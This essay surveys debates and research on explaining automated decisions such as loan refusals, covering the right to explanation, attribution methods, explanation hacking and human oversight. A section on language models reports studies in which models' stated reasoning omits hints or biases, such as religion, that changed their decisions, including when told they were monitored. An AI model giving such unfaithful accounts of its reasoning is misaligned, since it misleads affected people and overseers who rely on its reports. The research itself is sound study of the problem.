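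Vredenburgh bases the right to an explanation on people's interest in informed self-advocacy. People need to be able to represent their interests when an institution makes its rules, plan their lives to meet those rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. Josef K., whom the authorities in Kafka's *The Trial* arrest and execute without ever telling him the charge, can do none of this. Vredenburgh's real-life example is Washington, D.C., where schools fired teachers partly because of scores from a model that nobody could explain to them. The right applies to any hierarchical institution that people can't realistically avoid, whether or not it uses software.

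People need explanations as well as evidence that something went wrong, because they may not understand what the evidence means. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. All the applications involved personality tests, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Doctors had diagnosed him with bipolar disorder about eighteen months earlier. His father, a retired lawyer, saw what the result might mean and complained to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). Without his father's help, Behm would probably not have challenged the rejections. Similarly, a person who learns that an employer rejected her over her credit score is unlikely to know that the employer uses the score as a proxy for trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful proxy. She needs to know the rule and the reasons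 for it.

Vredenburgh calls this a rule-based normative explanation, and thinks institutions also owe people causal explanations. These are generalisations about what tends to cause the outcomes that the rules reward, such as what makes people likely to repay loans. They describe society, not how a model reached one decision.

The test of cost raises a dilemma. A simple explanation may be too crude to use and a detailed one may be too hard to understand, while tailoring one to each person would cost institutions too much. Vredenburgh proposes that institutions describe their rules at a high level and provide free experts, much as welfare offices used to provide caseworkers. She cites the Australian government's automated system for welfare debts, which spread people's annual income evenly over the year, so those with seasonal work appeared to have earned too much in the weeks when they claimed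 benefits. Once campaigners publicised the general method, people could correct false debt notices without knowing how the system had processed their own records.

This kind of explanation might have served the loan applicant better than the attribution she received. Suppose the lender had written, "We mark down people with less than a year in their job, because they default more often." She has been in her job for 18 months, so she would have known that the rule shouldn't have counted against her.

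The model still matters in Vredenburgh's account, because a high-level description of the rules has to be roughly true of it. Some models may be too complex for any such description. When the stakes are high and a decision harms people or concerns something they are entitled to, she would rule out opaque procedures that give them no chance to learn how to meet the rules. She accepts vaguer explanations when an institution distributes benefits.

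### The case against the right

One of Taylor's three objections is that explanations may not be available. Taylor holds that we can explain a decision by identifying a factor without which it would have gone differently, but that we may not be able to identify such factors reliably in complex models. This objection is weaker for simple factors because, as Huang and Grote note, software can easily generate counterfactuals without examining the model's internal workings. It is stronger when people need to know why a factor counts.

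Taylor also doubts that it makes sense to ask a machine for reasons, and compares this to asking a cloud why it rained on you. People have reasons, but an automated system has them at most by proxy, from the company that uses it. Taylor adds that companies usually hide those reasons. The point about machines is a good objection to premise 3, but it barely affects Vredenburgh's argument, which calls for the institution's reasons. If a company is hiding them, that seems to support a right to hear them.

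The remaining objection is that a right to explanation would burden institutions. Taylor thinks it would subject them to far more scrutiny than bank managers or actuaries faced, so the case for it would have to be very strong. Vredenburgh replies that the law already requires many decision-makers, including American lenders and British employers, to give reasons, and that they seem to cope.

Taylor would rather evaluate automated systems by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich, that is reason enough to act against it, even if nobody knows why it does so. This approach suits harms that show up only across many people. *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) similarly argues that most algorithmic bias is inadvertent and that inputs and weights may not reveal it, even if a company fully discloses them. It also warns that a right to explanation relies on individuals to challenge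 decisions, when very few have ever used their existing right to see their data. But evaluating overall outcomes doesn't help the loan applicant, because a lender with excellent statistics can still be wrong about her. Taylor concedes that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would protect individual autonomy.

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, consider several versions of the right, including rights to an explanation of a particular bureaucratic decision and to a higher-level explanation of the whole system. They conclude that each version is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or worse than some alternative at giving people what they want from it. They accept that an explanation is occasionally the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right.

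The applicant's case partly supports them, since a copy of her file would have exposed the error as well as any explanation. Their claim about rarity is harder to assess, because errors that only an explanation would reveal are hard to count where nobody gives explanations. Even if these errors are rare, that may not settle the matter, since everyone has a right against wrongful arrest although few people will ever face it.

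### Other foundations for the right

Some philosophers accept that institutions owe people explanations but doubt that self-advocacy is enough to justify this duty. Lazar (2024) appeals to political legitimacy. In Taylor's summary, automated systems intensify existing relations of power, so those who authorise the use of power must be able to determine that it is being used legitimately and with proper authority. Lazar calls this a publicity requirement. The institution owes the explanation to the public, even if no refused applicant asks for one. This argument fits government agencies best. It is less clear who authorises a private lender's power, or whether its customers could claim an explanation on the same ground.

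Huang and Grote report that Grant, Behrends and Basl (2025) and Dishaw (2025) look for a more basic foundation than self-advocacy. Grant, Behrends and Basl focus on the consideration that decision-makers owe the people they decide about. If this is the foundation, the lender could wrong the applicant by how it reached its decision, even if she did not want to appeal or reapply. An explanation would then matter as evidence of whether the lender had considered her case properly.

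Dishaw holds that justifying an algorithmic decision requires giving the reasons for that particular decision. This conflicts with Pamuk's proposal, under which a lender could justify its choice of model, its testing and its effects on society without giving an applicant a reason for refusing her. Dishaw seems right about the applicant's complaint and Pamuk about the public's. But Dishaw's position supports the argument's conclusion only if the reasons for a particular decision must come from the model.

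### "Accuracy is not all you need!"

These defences all concern what institutions owe people, so critics who care only about results could ignore them. In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) tries to persuade these critics, who hold that an opaque system is acceptable if it is reliable enough. One of them, the philosopher Alex London, observes that doctors have often used effective treatments without understanding why they worked, and argues that preferring a less accurate but explainable system would harm patients.

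Buijsman accepts for the sake of argument that only outcomes matter, but denies that a system's accuracy determines them. In high-stakes settings, a person usually makes the final decision after seeing the system's output. In one experiment he cites, participants had to spot deceptive hotel reviews with help from a system that was right 86% of the time. They were right 55.5% of the time without it and 53.9% with it, because when they disagreed with it they mostly kept their own answer. Buijsman thinks good explanations would help people judge when to follow a system.

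His other argument is that institutions improve over time by letting people contest decisions and by finding out who or what went wrong. A person can contest faulty data if she can see it, but to contest the reasoning she has to know what it was. Developers need similar information to stop an error from recurring. Sometimes the pattern of errors is enough, as when Tesla's driving software took the full moon for an orange traffic light, but subtler errors are much harder to diagnose. A lender with a slightly less accurate model that it can correct might therefore make fewer mistakes over ten years than one with a more accurate model that it can't correct.

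This is a good reply to anyone who considers only accuracy at deployment, but it doesn't show that accountability always requires an explanation of the model. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system still produces better results despite these difficulties, there is no outcome-based objection to it. He also reports that the usual explanation tools barely improve people's decisions, and suggests this is because the tools don't help people understand the system. He may be right, but this makes his claim hard to refute, since he can attribute every disappointing result to the tool.

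In his practical proposal, he abandons premise 3 altogether. He argues that the final decision is what institutions must be able to explain, and that they can often arrange things so that the explanation needn't mention the model. He describes a health insurer whose system automatically pays the claims it scores highly. Employees assess the rest without AI, and can explain every rejection because they made it themselves.

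A lender could do the same by letting its model approve loans but never refuse them. An officer would assess the applicant's file without seeing the 0.46, and might well ask for payslips. The officer would still know that the model hadn't approved the applicant, which could count against her from the start. Buijsman also says that approvals don't need to be accounted for, but sometimes they do. If the model approved most young applicants immediately and sent most older ones to the slower queue, the older ones would have a grievance even if they all got their loans, and the officers couldn't explain why the model had sorted people that way.

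### A perfect explanation and no remedy

Suppose the lender tells the applicant everything, including the 8 months, the size of the deduction and the score she would have had with the right figure. But the lender has no complaints procedure, and no court or regulator will hear her. She understands the refusal perfectly, but the lender isn't accountable to her, because her judgment has no consequences for the lender. The most she can do is go to the newspapers. If the lender fears the publicity, it is a little accountable after all, since Bovens allows informal consequences.

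Stewart found something close to this in a survey of 168 legal cases about algorithms. In all six cases against online platforms, the claimants got full scrutiny of the algorithm but lost because Section 230, an American law, gives platforms immunity. Six cases are too few to generalise from, but these claimants got a hearing without any prospect of consequences for the platform.

An explanation without a remedy can even make the institution more powerful. Pamuk imagines a child protection agency whose software tells parents what they would have to change to keep their child, such as getting mental health treatment or moving house. The parents can't question the advice and hardly dare to ignore it. They know more than before, but they now answer to an agency that isn't accountable to them. Vredenburgh accepts that nobody can overturn a refusal of benefits with an explanation alone, but she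 adds that an appeals process is useless to people who can't tell whether they should appeal.

So explanation can exist without accountability, and a law that grants only an explanation may leave the institution as unaccountable as before.

### No explanation, but payment for every error

Now suppose that the lender explains nothing, but must pay €1,000 to everyone it wrongly refuses. It has a strong incentive to keep its files accurate, and the applicant might prefer the money to an attribution. The payments make the lender liable, but liability is only one part of accountability. The lender is not accountable in Bovens's sense, because it never has to explain or justify its conduct. It could go on making the same mistakes as long as the payments cost less than checking its files.

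Suppose a regulator also summons the lender and asks why it wrongly refuses so many people and what it has done about it. The lender can answer with test results, records of how it checks its data, and its reasons for setting the pass mark where it did. The regulator can then judge those answers and raise the payment to €5,000. The lender is now fully accountable to the regulator, although nobody has explained the model. The argument's conclusion is therefore false as a general claim.

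According to Stewart, the EEOC compared outcomes across many applicants and showed that hiring software at the tutoring company iTutorGroup was filtering out those over 55. The company settled for $365,000 in 2023. An explanation of any one applicant's rejection would not have revealed this pattern.

The payment scheme applies to "every error", but some errors are hard to detect. A lender's wrongful refusal is less visible than a self-driving car hitting a wall, because the applicant never gets the loan and so can't show that she would have repaid it. Someone has to look for these errors. An inspector with access to files and payslips would find the incorrect 8 months without knowing anything about the model. If the model had instead misjudged a correct file, as in the case of the transfer between branches, the inspector might not recognise the refusal as an error without examining how the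 model reached it. Explanation software could help with that if it describes the model correctly.

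## Whether a machine-generated explanation describes the decision that was made

Explanation software can help an inspector only if its account of the model is faithful, and a convincing account may not be. Researchers call an explanation plausible if people find it believable. Suppose the lender had told the loan applicant that it refused her because of a poor repayment history. Most people would accept that reason, but the lender's model has no data on repayment history. The explanation would be plausible but unfaithful, and nobody could discover this without comparing the letter with the model.

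American credit law requires lenders to state the "principal reasons" for a refusal. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), those reasons must relate to factors the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out any principal reason. The rule is partly meant to prevent discrimination. If a plausible reason were enough, a lender that had rejected someone because of her race could give a harmless reason instead.

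*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires a faithful explanation to identify all the causally important factors and describe correctly how they combined to produce the decision. The explanation doesn't have to report every step of the calculation, but it can be unfaithful if it omits one of those factors.

### How software calculates an attribution

Suppose the lender's model starts from a fixed value and applies three rules:

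- It adds 0.01 for every €1,000 of income.
- It adds 0.006 for every month in the current job, up to 24 months.
- It subtracts 0.015 for every €1,000 of debt, up to €10,000. Debt above that makes no difference.

The applicant earns €30,000 and owes €14,000, and her file wrongly records that she has been in her job for 8 months. These figures produce her score of 0.46.

One popular attribution method, LIME, makes many altered copies of her file and runs the model on each. It then fits a straight-line formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies that most resemble her file. The slopes of that formula are the explanation. If the copies have debts between €12,000 and €16,000, the slope for debt is zero, because the model's output doesn't change as debt rises above €10,000. The slope for time in the job is 0.006 a month, so LIME ranks her time in the job above her debt.

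SHAP, the other popular method, starts from another customer's file and replaces the entries with the applicant's, one at a time, recording how much each replacement changes the score. In many models, the size of each change depends on the order of the replacements, for example if a short time in the job counts more heavily against people with debts. SHAP therefore averages over the possible orders, which gives each input its "Shapley value". It usually averages over many other customers' files as well.

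In this model the order doesn't matter, so the calculation is short. Her debt subtracts 0.15, and the average customer's debt subtracts 0.06, so debt gets −0.09. Her 8 months in the job add 0.048, against an average of 0.108, so time in the job gets −0.06. Her income gets +0.06. The lender sent her this attribution, which ranks debt first.

Both calculations are correct, but LIME estimates the effect of small changes to her file, while SHAP compares her with other customers. LIME could show her that paying off €1,000 wouldn't help, and SHAP could show her that her debt is the main reason she scores below average.

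Whoever runs the software also makes choices within each method. For example, if LIME's copies include debts below €10,000, debt has a negative slope again. LIME also usually generates these copies at random, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists instability among LIME's drawbacks.

The important choice in SHAP is the baseline. Suppose the software compares the applicant only with customers who narrowly passed, whose scores average 0.53. They earn more than the average customer, owe more, and have been in their jobs slightly longer. Compared with them, she gets +0.03 for income, −0.03 for debt and −0.07 for time in the job. Added to 0.53, these figures still give her score of 0.46, but time in the job is now the largest factor.

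*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) warns that the exact sum shows only that the attribution accounts for the difference from the chosen reference, not that the reference was appropriate. With six groups of inputs, an exact calculation takes 64 runs of the model for each reference customer, and every extra group doubles the number. Software therefore often takes shortcuts, such as using a small sample of reference customers. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) investigates how much explanations change when the software draws a different sample of 100 cases.

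Even a correct attribution may not tell people what they most want to know. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for moderately complex models, attribution methods that are complete and linear can be no better than random guessing for inferring how the model behaves. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference from the baseline, and linear if the attribution for a sum of two models is the sum of their attributions. SHAP has both properties. The applicant's case suggests why such methods can fail. She would naturally infer from the −0.09 that paying off some debt would raise her score, but paying off the first €4,000 would not change it. Bilodeau and colleagues add that running the model repeatedly to answer a definite question can work better than an attribution.

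### How software finds a counterfactual

To find a counterfactual explanation, software changes the entries in the applicant's file, runs the model on each version, and keeps the versions that pass. It then reports the one closest to her real file. All of these statements are true of the lender's model:

- She would have passed with an income of €34,000 instead of €30,000.
- She would have passed with 15 months in the job instead of 8.
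- She would have passed with a debt of €7,300 instead of €14,000.

Which change is closest depends on how the software compares euros with months. If it measures each change as a percentage of her current figure, the income change is closest, at 13%. If it measures each change against how much customers usually differ, the change in time in the job may be closest, because seven months is a small difference between two people's careers.

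A model with more inputs has more possible counterfactuals. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) reports more than 100 for each person in a German credit dataset with 20 inputs. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals produced for one model also changed the decision of another model that had originally made the same decision.

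Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by entering the changed figures and seeing whether the decision changes. But the applicant can easily misread it. If the lender tells her that she would have passed with a higher income, she may conclude that her income counted against her, when according to the attribution it was the only thing in her favour.

### How often the methods disagree

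*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, 21 of whom had often seen explanation methods give conflicting accounts of the same prediction. One interviewee described two explanations of a loan refusal that differed on whether a bankruptcy had counted towards the refusal or against it.

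Krishna and colleagues compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. The methods disagreed more on the German credit data than on criminal-justice data with fewer inputs, and they tended to disagree more when the model was more complex. On news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top words. In a separate survey, the researchers showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

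Some of this disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things, but it matters more when a lender has to put one reason at the top of a letter. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared SHAP and LIME on credit data and found that they agreed on eight of the ten most important inputs but not on their order. SHAP ranked LIME's top input, whether the borrower owned a home, eleventh. SHAP's rankings for five different models were more alike than the SHAP and LIME rankings were, so in this comparison the choice of explanation method affected the rankings more than the choice of model did.

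An explanation can also depend on the choice of model. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) examined Taiwanese credit card data and found that the strongest and weakest inputs kept similar ranks across models, while the ranks of those in the middle changed. So if a refusal letter lists four reasons, the last two may well depend on which model the lender trained.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, when inputs are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once, so better software can't remove this problem. Suppose that income and savings usually rise together, and that one of two equally accurate models relies more on income and the other relies more on savings. A ranking that stays the same for both models must be wrong about one of them, unless it leaves the two inputs unranked.

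This result is less worrying for the applicant than it sounds, because she can ask for a faithful account of the particular model that refused her, even if a retrained one would need a different account. Stability matters more to someone who wants to learn what makes borrowers risky in general.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. Data scientists would then have to choose between conflicting explanations less often. But two methods can agree and both fail to answer the applicant's question, so agreement that the developer has trained into the model is weak evidence that an explanation is good.

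### Choosing the convenient truth

Bordt and colleagues argue that the freedom to choose among explanations does the most harm when the parties want different things. A developer debugging a model can learn from several conflicting explanations. A lender would rather send a refused customer one that she can't use against it, and the lender chooses the explanation method, its settings, the reference customers and the model itself. Bordt and colleagues conclude that complicated models have no unique true reason for a decision, so a judge would struggle to say that a lender had given the wrong reason.

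I'd put the conclusion more narrowly.

 

Even if a refusal has no single main reason, some explanations of it are false. In the applicant's case, "You have a poor repayment history" is false. A counterfactual is also false if running the model with the changed inputs doesn't produce the result it predicts. An examiner can reject false explanations but has no obvious basis for choosing among the true ones.

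Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, warn that an institution can use that choice to pick the true explanation that suits it best. They call this explanation hacking, after p-hacking, in which a researcher tries one analysis after another and reports whichever gives a significant result. They are concerned with explanations meant for recourse, and would prefer ones that aim at understanding.

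The applicant's lender can easily hide the error by choosing which counterfactual to report. If it writes that she would have passed with 15 months in her job, she will reply that she has been there for 18, and the error will come to light. If it writes instead that she would have passed with an income of €34,000, she will probably accept the decision and ask for a raise. An auditor who reran the model would confirm either letter. A rule that fixed in advance which counterfactuals a lender must report would remove much of this freedom.

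Drawing on their research on insurance pricing, Fei Huang and Giles Hooker report in Wharton's *When AI Transparency Backfires* that a company can make a biased model look fair in the plots that boards and regulators rely on. They advise organisations to check the model's outputs for real groups of customers.

### Language models that state their own reasons

A lender could instead give the application to a language model and ask it for a decision with reasons. Many such models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Readers can easily take this text for a record of how the model reached its decision. Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought and estimated that 21.7% treated them as such a record.

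A model's explanation of its answer can differ from the computation that produced the answer. Barez and colleagues describe research that traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. It partly used something like a lookup table for sums of about that size. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, it described carrying digits, as taught in school. People can be wrong about their own reasoning too, but a model's account isn't necessarily better just because the model wrote it.

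Tracing a computation like this is difficult, so researchers usually test faithfulness by changing an input:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that favours a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes it is B.
3. If the answer changes to B, they count the hint as having influenced it.
4. They check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint.

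Anthropic researchers used this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 models with public weights and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Larger models weren't clearly more likely to acknowledge the hints. On average, the models acknowledged hints from unauthorised access to the answers 79.4% of the time, but acknowledged hints that they had given the same answer before only 35.5% of the time.

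These rates depend heavily on the details of the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's version, almost twice its earlier result, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. Young also scored the same responses in two ways, which gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. So the figures are better evidence that models often omit influences than of how often a particular model omits them.

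Another of Young's results may matter more to someone in the applicant's position. A rough keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning passages but only 28.6% of the final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that the models suppress the information, though they may just be leaving it out of a short answer. Either way, an applicant who received only the answer wouldn't learn that the hint had influenced it.

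A real application rarely contains a remark about a professor, and the influence is more likely to come from a document that the system retrieves. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 15 models, when given information about a user's preferences, such as political views, recorded in their reasoning a decision to tailor the answer to those preferences. All 15 recorded it less often when the information came through a software tool than when it was in the user's message. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material such as emails. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably make them record it more often.

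Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, come closest to the applicant's situation. They gave seven language models thousands of loan, job and university applications in pairs that differed in one respect, and looked for differences that changed the decision but were missing from the stated reasons. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where religion changed the decision. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one application and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

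Both of those explanations would look fine to a loan officer who saw only one application. The loan applications were synthetic, and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact biases may not carry over to current systems. But the method would work on a current system, because it only requires submitting applications and reading the responses.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain of thought can omit a hint and still be faithful in what it includes, because any short account of a huge computation has to leave things out. They took chains of thought that had failed the hint test and applied other tests, such as replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis to see whether the answer changed. For some models, more than half of the failures passed another test, so the written reasoning seemed to contribute to the answer. When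 they sampled up to 16 responses to a question, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor rose to nearly 90% for one model. For hints in the form of metadata or visual marks, extra samples made little difference.

This is a fair objection to calling all such reasoning fake, and an incomplete account may be good enough for a developer who can ask for 16 of them. But an applicant gets only one letter, and if it leaves out the factor that changed the decision, it fails the American rule on principal reasons, even if researchers would call it incomplete rather than unfaithful.

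### Models that need no separate explanation

Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that institutions should use interpretable models instead. An explanation from separate software can be wrong about the model. If it matched the model in every case, a lender could discard the model and use the explanation to make its decisions. A short scorecard needs no separate explanation, because people can read the rules that produced the score.

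This deals with unfaithful explanations, but it doesn't settle which reason was the main one. The lender's three rules above are a scorecard that anyone can read, yet LIME and SHAP ranked the applicant's debt and her time in the job differently. American lenders used scorecards long before machine learning, and the credit rules let them select the principal reasons in different ways.

A lender with a short scorecard can avoid the choice by sending the applicant the whole calculation. She would see the three rules, the points she got under each, and the 8 months. A lender couldn't do this with a model that has hundreds of interacting inputs. Bordt and colleagues also expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, though in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested this where the parties' interests conflict.

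Scorecards need structured inputs, and much of what lenders and employers read is free text. A lender could have a language model extract the facts from an applicant's documents and leave the decision to a scorecard. But if the language model misread 18 months as 8, the scorecard's explanation would faithfully describe a decision based on the wrong number.

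## Whether explanations help the people who supervise a system

A person who sees the wrong number in a faithful explanation might notice it. Suppose an officer at the lender looks at every refusal before it goes out, and the software shows her the attribution as well as the score. It seems obvious that she will catch more errors than an officer who sees only the score. But four things have to be true for this to happen:

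- The explanation reveals the error. "Time in job: −0.06" doesn't reveal it, but "8 months" beside an 18-month-old payslip does.
- The officer reads the explanation.
- She knows enough to judge it.
- She has the time to check it and the authority to overrule the model.

If each of these were true in 80% of cases, independently of the others, all four would be true in only 41%.

Researchers test this claim by giving people tasks with known answers and an AI's recommendations, some of them wrong, and varying whether an explanation comes with them. The most relevant measure is overreliance, the share of wrong recommendations that people accept. Overall accuracy can hide it. *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) reports a study by researchers from Stanford and the UK AI Security Institute in which 416 people checked an AI's answers, some with help from an AI assistant.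 People working alone judged 62.5% of the answers correctly, and people with help judged 61.7% or 64.5% correctly, depending on the assistant. But those working alone caught 36.7% of the AI's mistakes, while those with help caught 20.6%. Overall accuracy barely changed because the help also made people better at confirming right answers.

### Seeing how the model works

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Goldstein, Hofman, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether people correct a model's mistakes more often when they can see its formula. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help.

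The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Four groups received the same predictions for the same apartments, but two of the groups saw the formula and two saw a black box. The researchers also varied whether the model appeared to use two features of the apartment or eight. A fifth group had no model.

The short formula did help people understand the model. Those who saw it guessed the model's predictions with an average error of $132,000, compared with $206,000 to $261,000 in the other three groups.

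The researchers tested whether people caught errors by showing them a made-up apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its price was far too high. People who saw the formula could have worked this out, but their estimates stayed closer to the model's price than those of people who couldn't see the formula. The result was the same with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high.

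Goldstein and colleagues suspected that the formula distracted people from the odd apartment. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model's mistakes. In the fourth, with 800 people, some participants saw a message saying the apartment was unusual. They corrected the model more than the others did, and it made no difference whether they also saw the formula.

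A loan officer might likewise benefit more from a warning that the job record and the payslip don't match than from seeing the model's whole formula. But the participants in this study were ordinary people paid a flat fee, so they lost nothing by accepting a bad price.

Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* summarises research suggesting that workers question an algorithm's recommendations more when they know how it works. This improves decisions only if they question the recommendations that are wrong. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which an AI system predicted from people's biographies whether they were teachers or professors. Participants overrode it 4.5 percentage points more often when the explanation highlighted words such as "she" than when it highlighted words such as "research". They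 suspected gender bias, but those overrides were no more accurate than the others.

### Explanations compared with a confidence score

Software can also show a supervisor how confident the model is, which takes less work than explaining its recommendation. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2020) tested whether adding explanations to a confidence score helps people more than the score alone. About 100 people in each condition judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test.

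On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. With the AI's recommendations and confidence scores, people were right 89% of the time. When the software also highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI, they were right 88% of the time, which was not significantly different. Explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks either.

On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people less accurate when that answer was wrong. Lack of motivation is an unlikely cause, since the researchers paid for every correct answer and, on the reviews, added bonuses that nobody could earn by copying the AI. Poor explanations don't seem to be the cause either, because the law school explanations came from a test-preparation book and from one of the researchers. Bansal and colleagues also tried adding an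 argument for the second-best answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't improve.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference to these results.

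Explanations may still help in some cases, because results varied so much between experiments that helpful and harmful explanations could have cancelled out. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that an explanation's effect depends on factors such as the type of AI, but they had too few studies to test this.

The outcome did depend on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks that the same researchers tested using the same set-up. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. A loan officer may be worse than the model at predicting who will repay,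 and therefore a poor judge of its predictions, but much better at noticing that a payslip contradicts the file.

Professional training doesn't always enable people to recognise a biased system, even when they are given explanations. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy was 9.1 percentage points lower with advice and explanations from a biased AI than without AI. This comparison doesn't show that the explanations caused the fall, but they failed to help the clinicians recognise the bias.

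### Explanations that people can check

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people who accept wrong advice often choose to do so, perhaps without realising it, by weighing the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much easier.

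To test this, researchers asked 340 people which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time. For half the participants, it also highlighted a route to that exit. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so the explanation always contained proof of the error.

The highlighted route made no difference to overreliance in small mazes, which people could easily solve themselves. In the largest mazes, of 50 by 50 squares, it clearly reduced overreliance. The estimated effect was 1.74 on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, with a 95% credible interval from 0.89 to 2.76. For medium mazes the estimate was 0.92, with an interval from −0.31 to 2.08, so it is unclear whether the route helped there.

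The format of the explanation also mattered. Another 170 people received the route as written directions, such as "left, up, right". They accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the highlighted route, and did no better than people without an explanation. When the researchers instead coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. The group was tiny, but the result suggests that people don't follow an AI once they can see that it is wrong.

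This helps explain why Bansal and colleagues got such different results. A person can check a highlighted route against the maze on the same screen. Highlighting the positive words in a beer review gives the reader a reason to agree, but she still has to read the rest to find out whether the review is positive overall. An attribution has the same weakness, because the officer can't tell from "−0.06" whether the model should have subtracted anything.

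Recent experiments on fact-checking fit this account. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked claims the AI was unsure about. Some saw only the evidence it had found and the search results, not its verdict. When the AI's verdict was right, they were accurate 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without the evidence. When its verdict was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, not a significant difference. Evidence was the only kind of help that improved accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong.

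*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) also concentrated on questions where the AI was unsure. Seeing the AI's answers made people considerably more accurate on the 46 questions it got right, but not meaningfully more accurate on the 76 it got wrong, where they adopted its answer more often than not. This pattern did not appear when people worked on smaller parts of the question without seeing the AI's answers.

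An explanation in words can still work if it points people to the evidence. *Show me the evidence* (2026) tested explanations that picked out relevant passages from the evidence and described how each contributed to the AI's verdict. People accepted no more wrong verdicts with these explanations than with no explanation. The researchers suggest that people can spot a flawed argument more easily when they can see the evidence behind it, but warn that a system could mislead people with cherry-picked passages.

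### Explanations that mostly persuade

Language models can produce a fluent rationale for almost any recommendation. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested such rationales on 228 people who screened 48 early-stage innovations. Some worked alone, some saw a language model's recommendation, and some also saw its reasons. Across 3,002 decisions, people who had AI recommendations were 19% more likely to decide in line with them than those who worked alone. The written reasons increased compliance further but did not improve the decisions.

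Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports from a newer version of the paper that the rationales made people especially likely to follow recommendations to reject an idea, including some ideas that an independent expert panel would have advanced. The panel could also have been wrong about an unusual idea, so the experiment measures agreement with experts rather than which innovations later succeeded.

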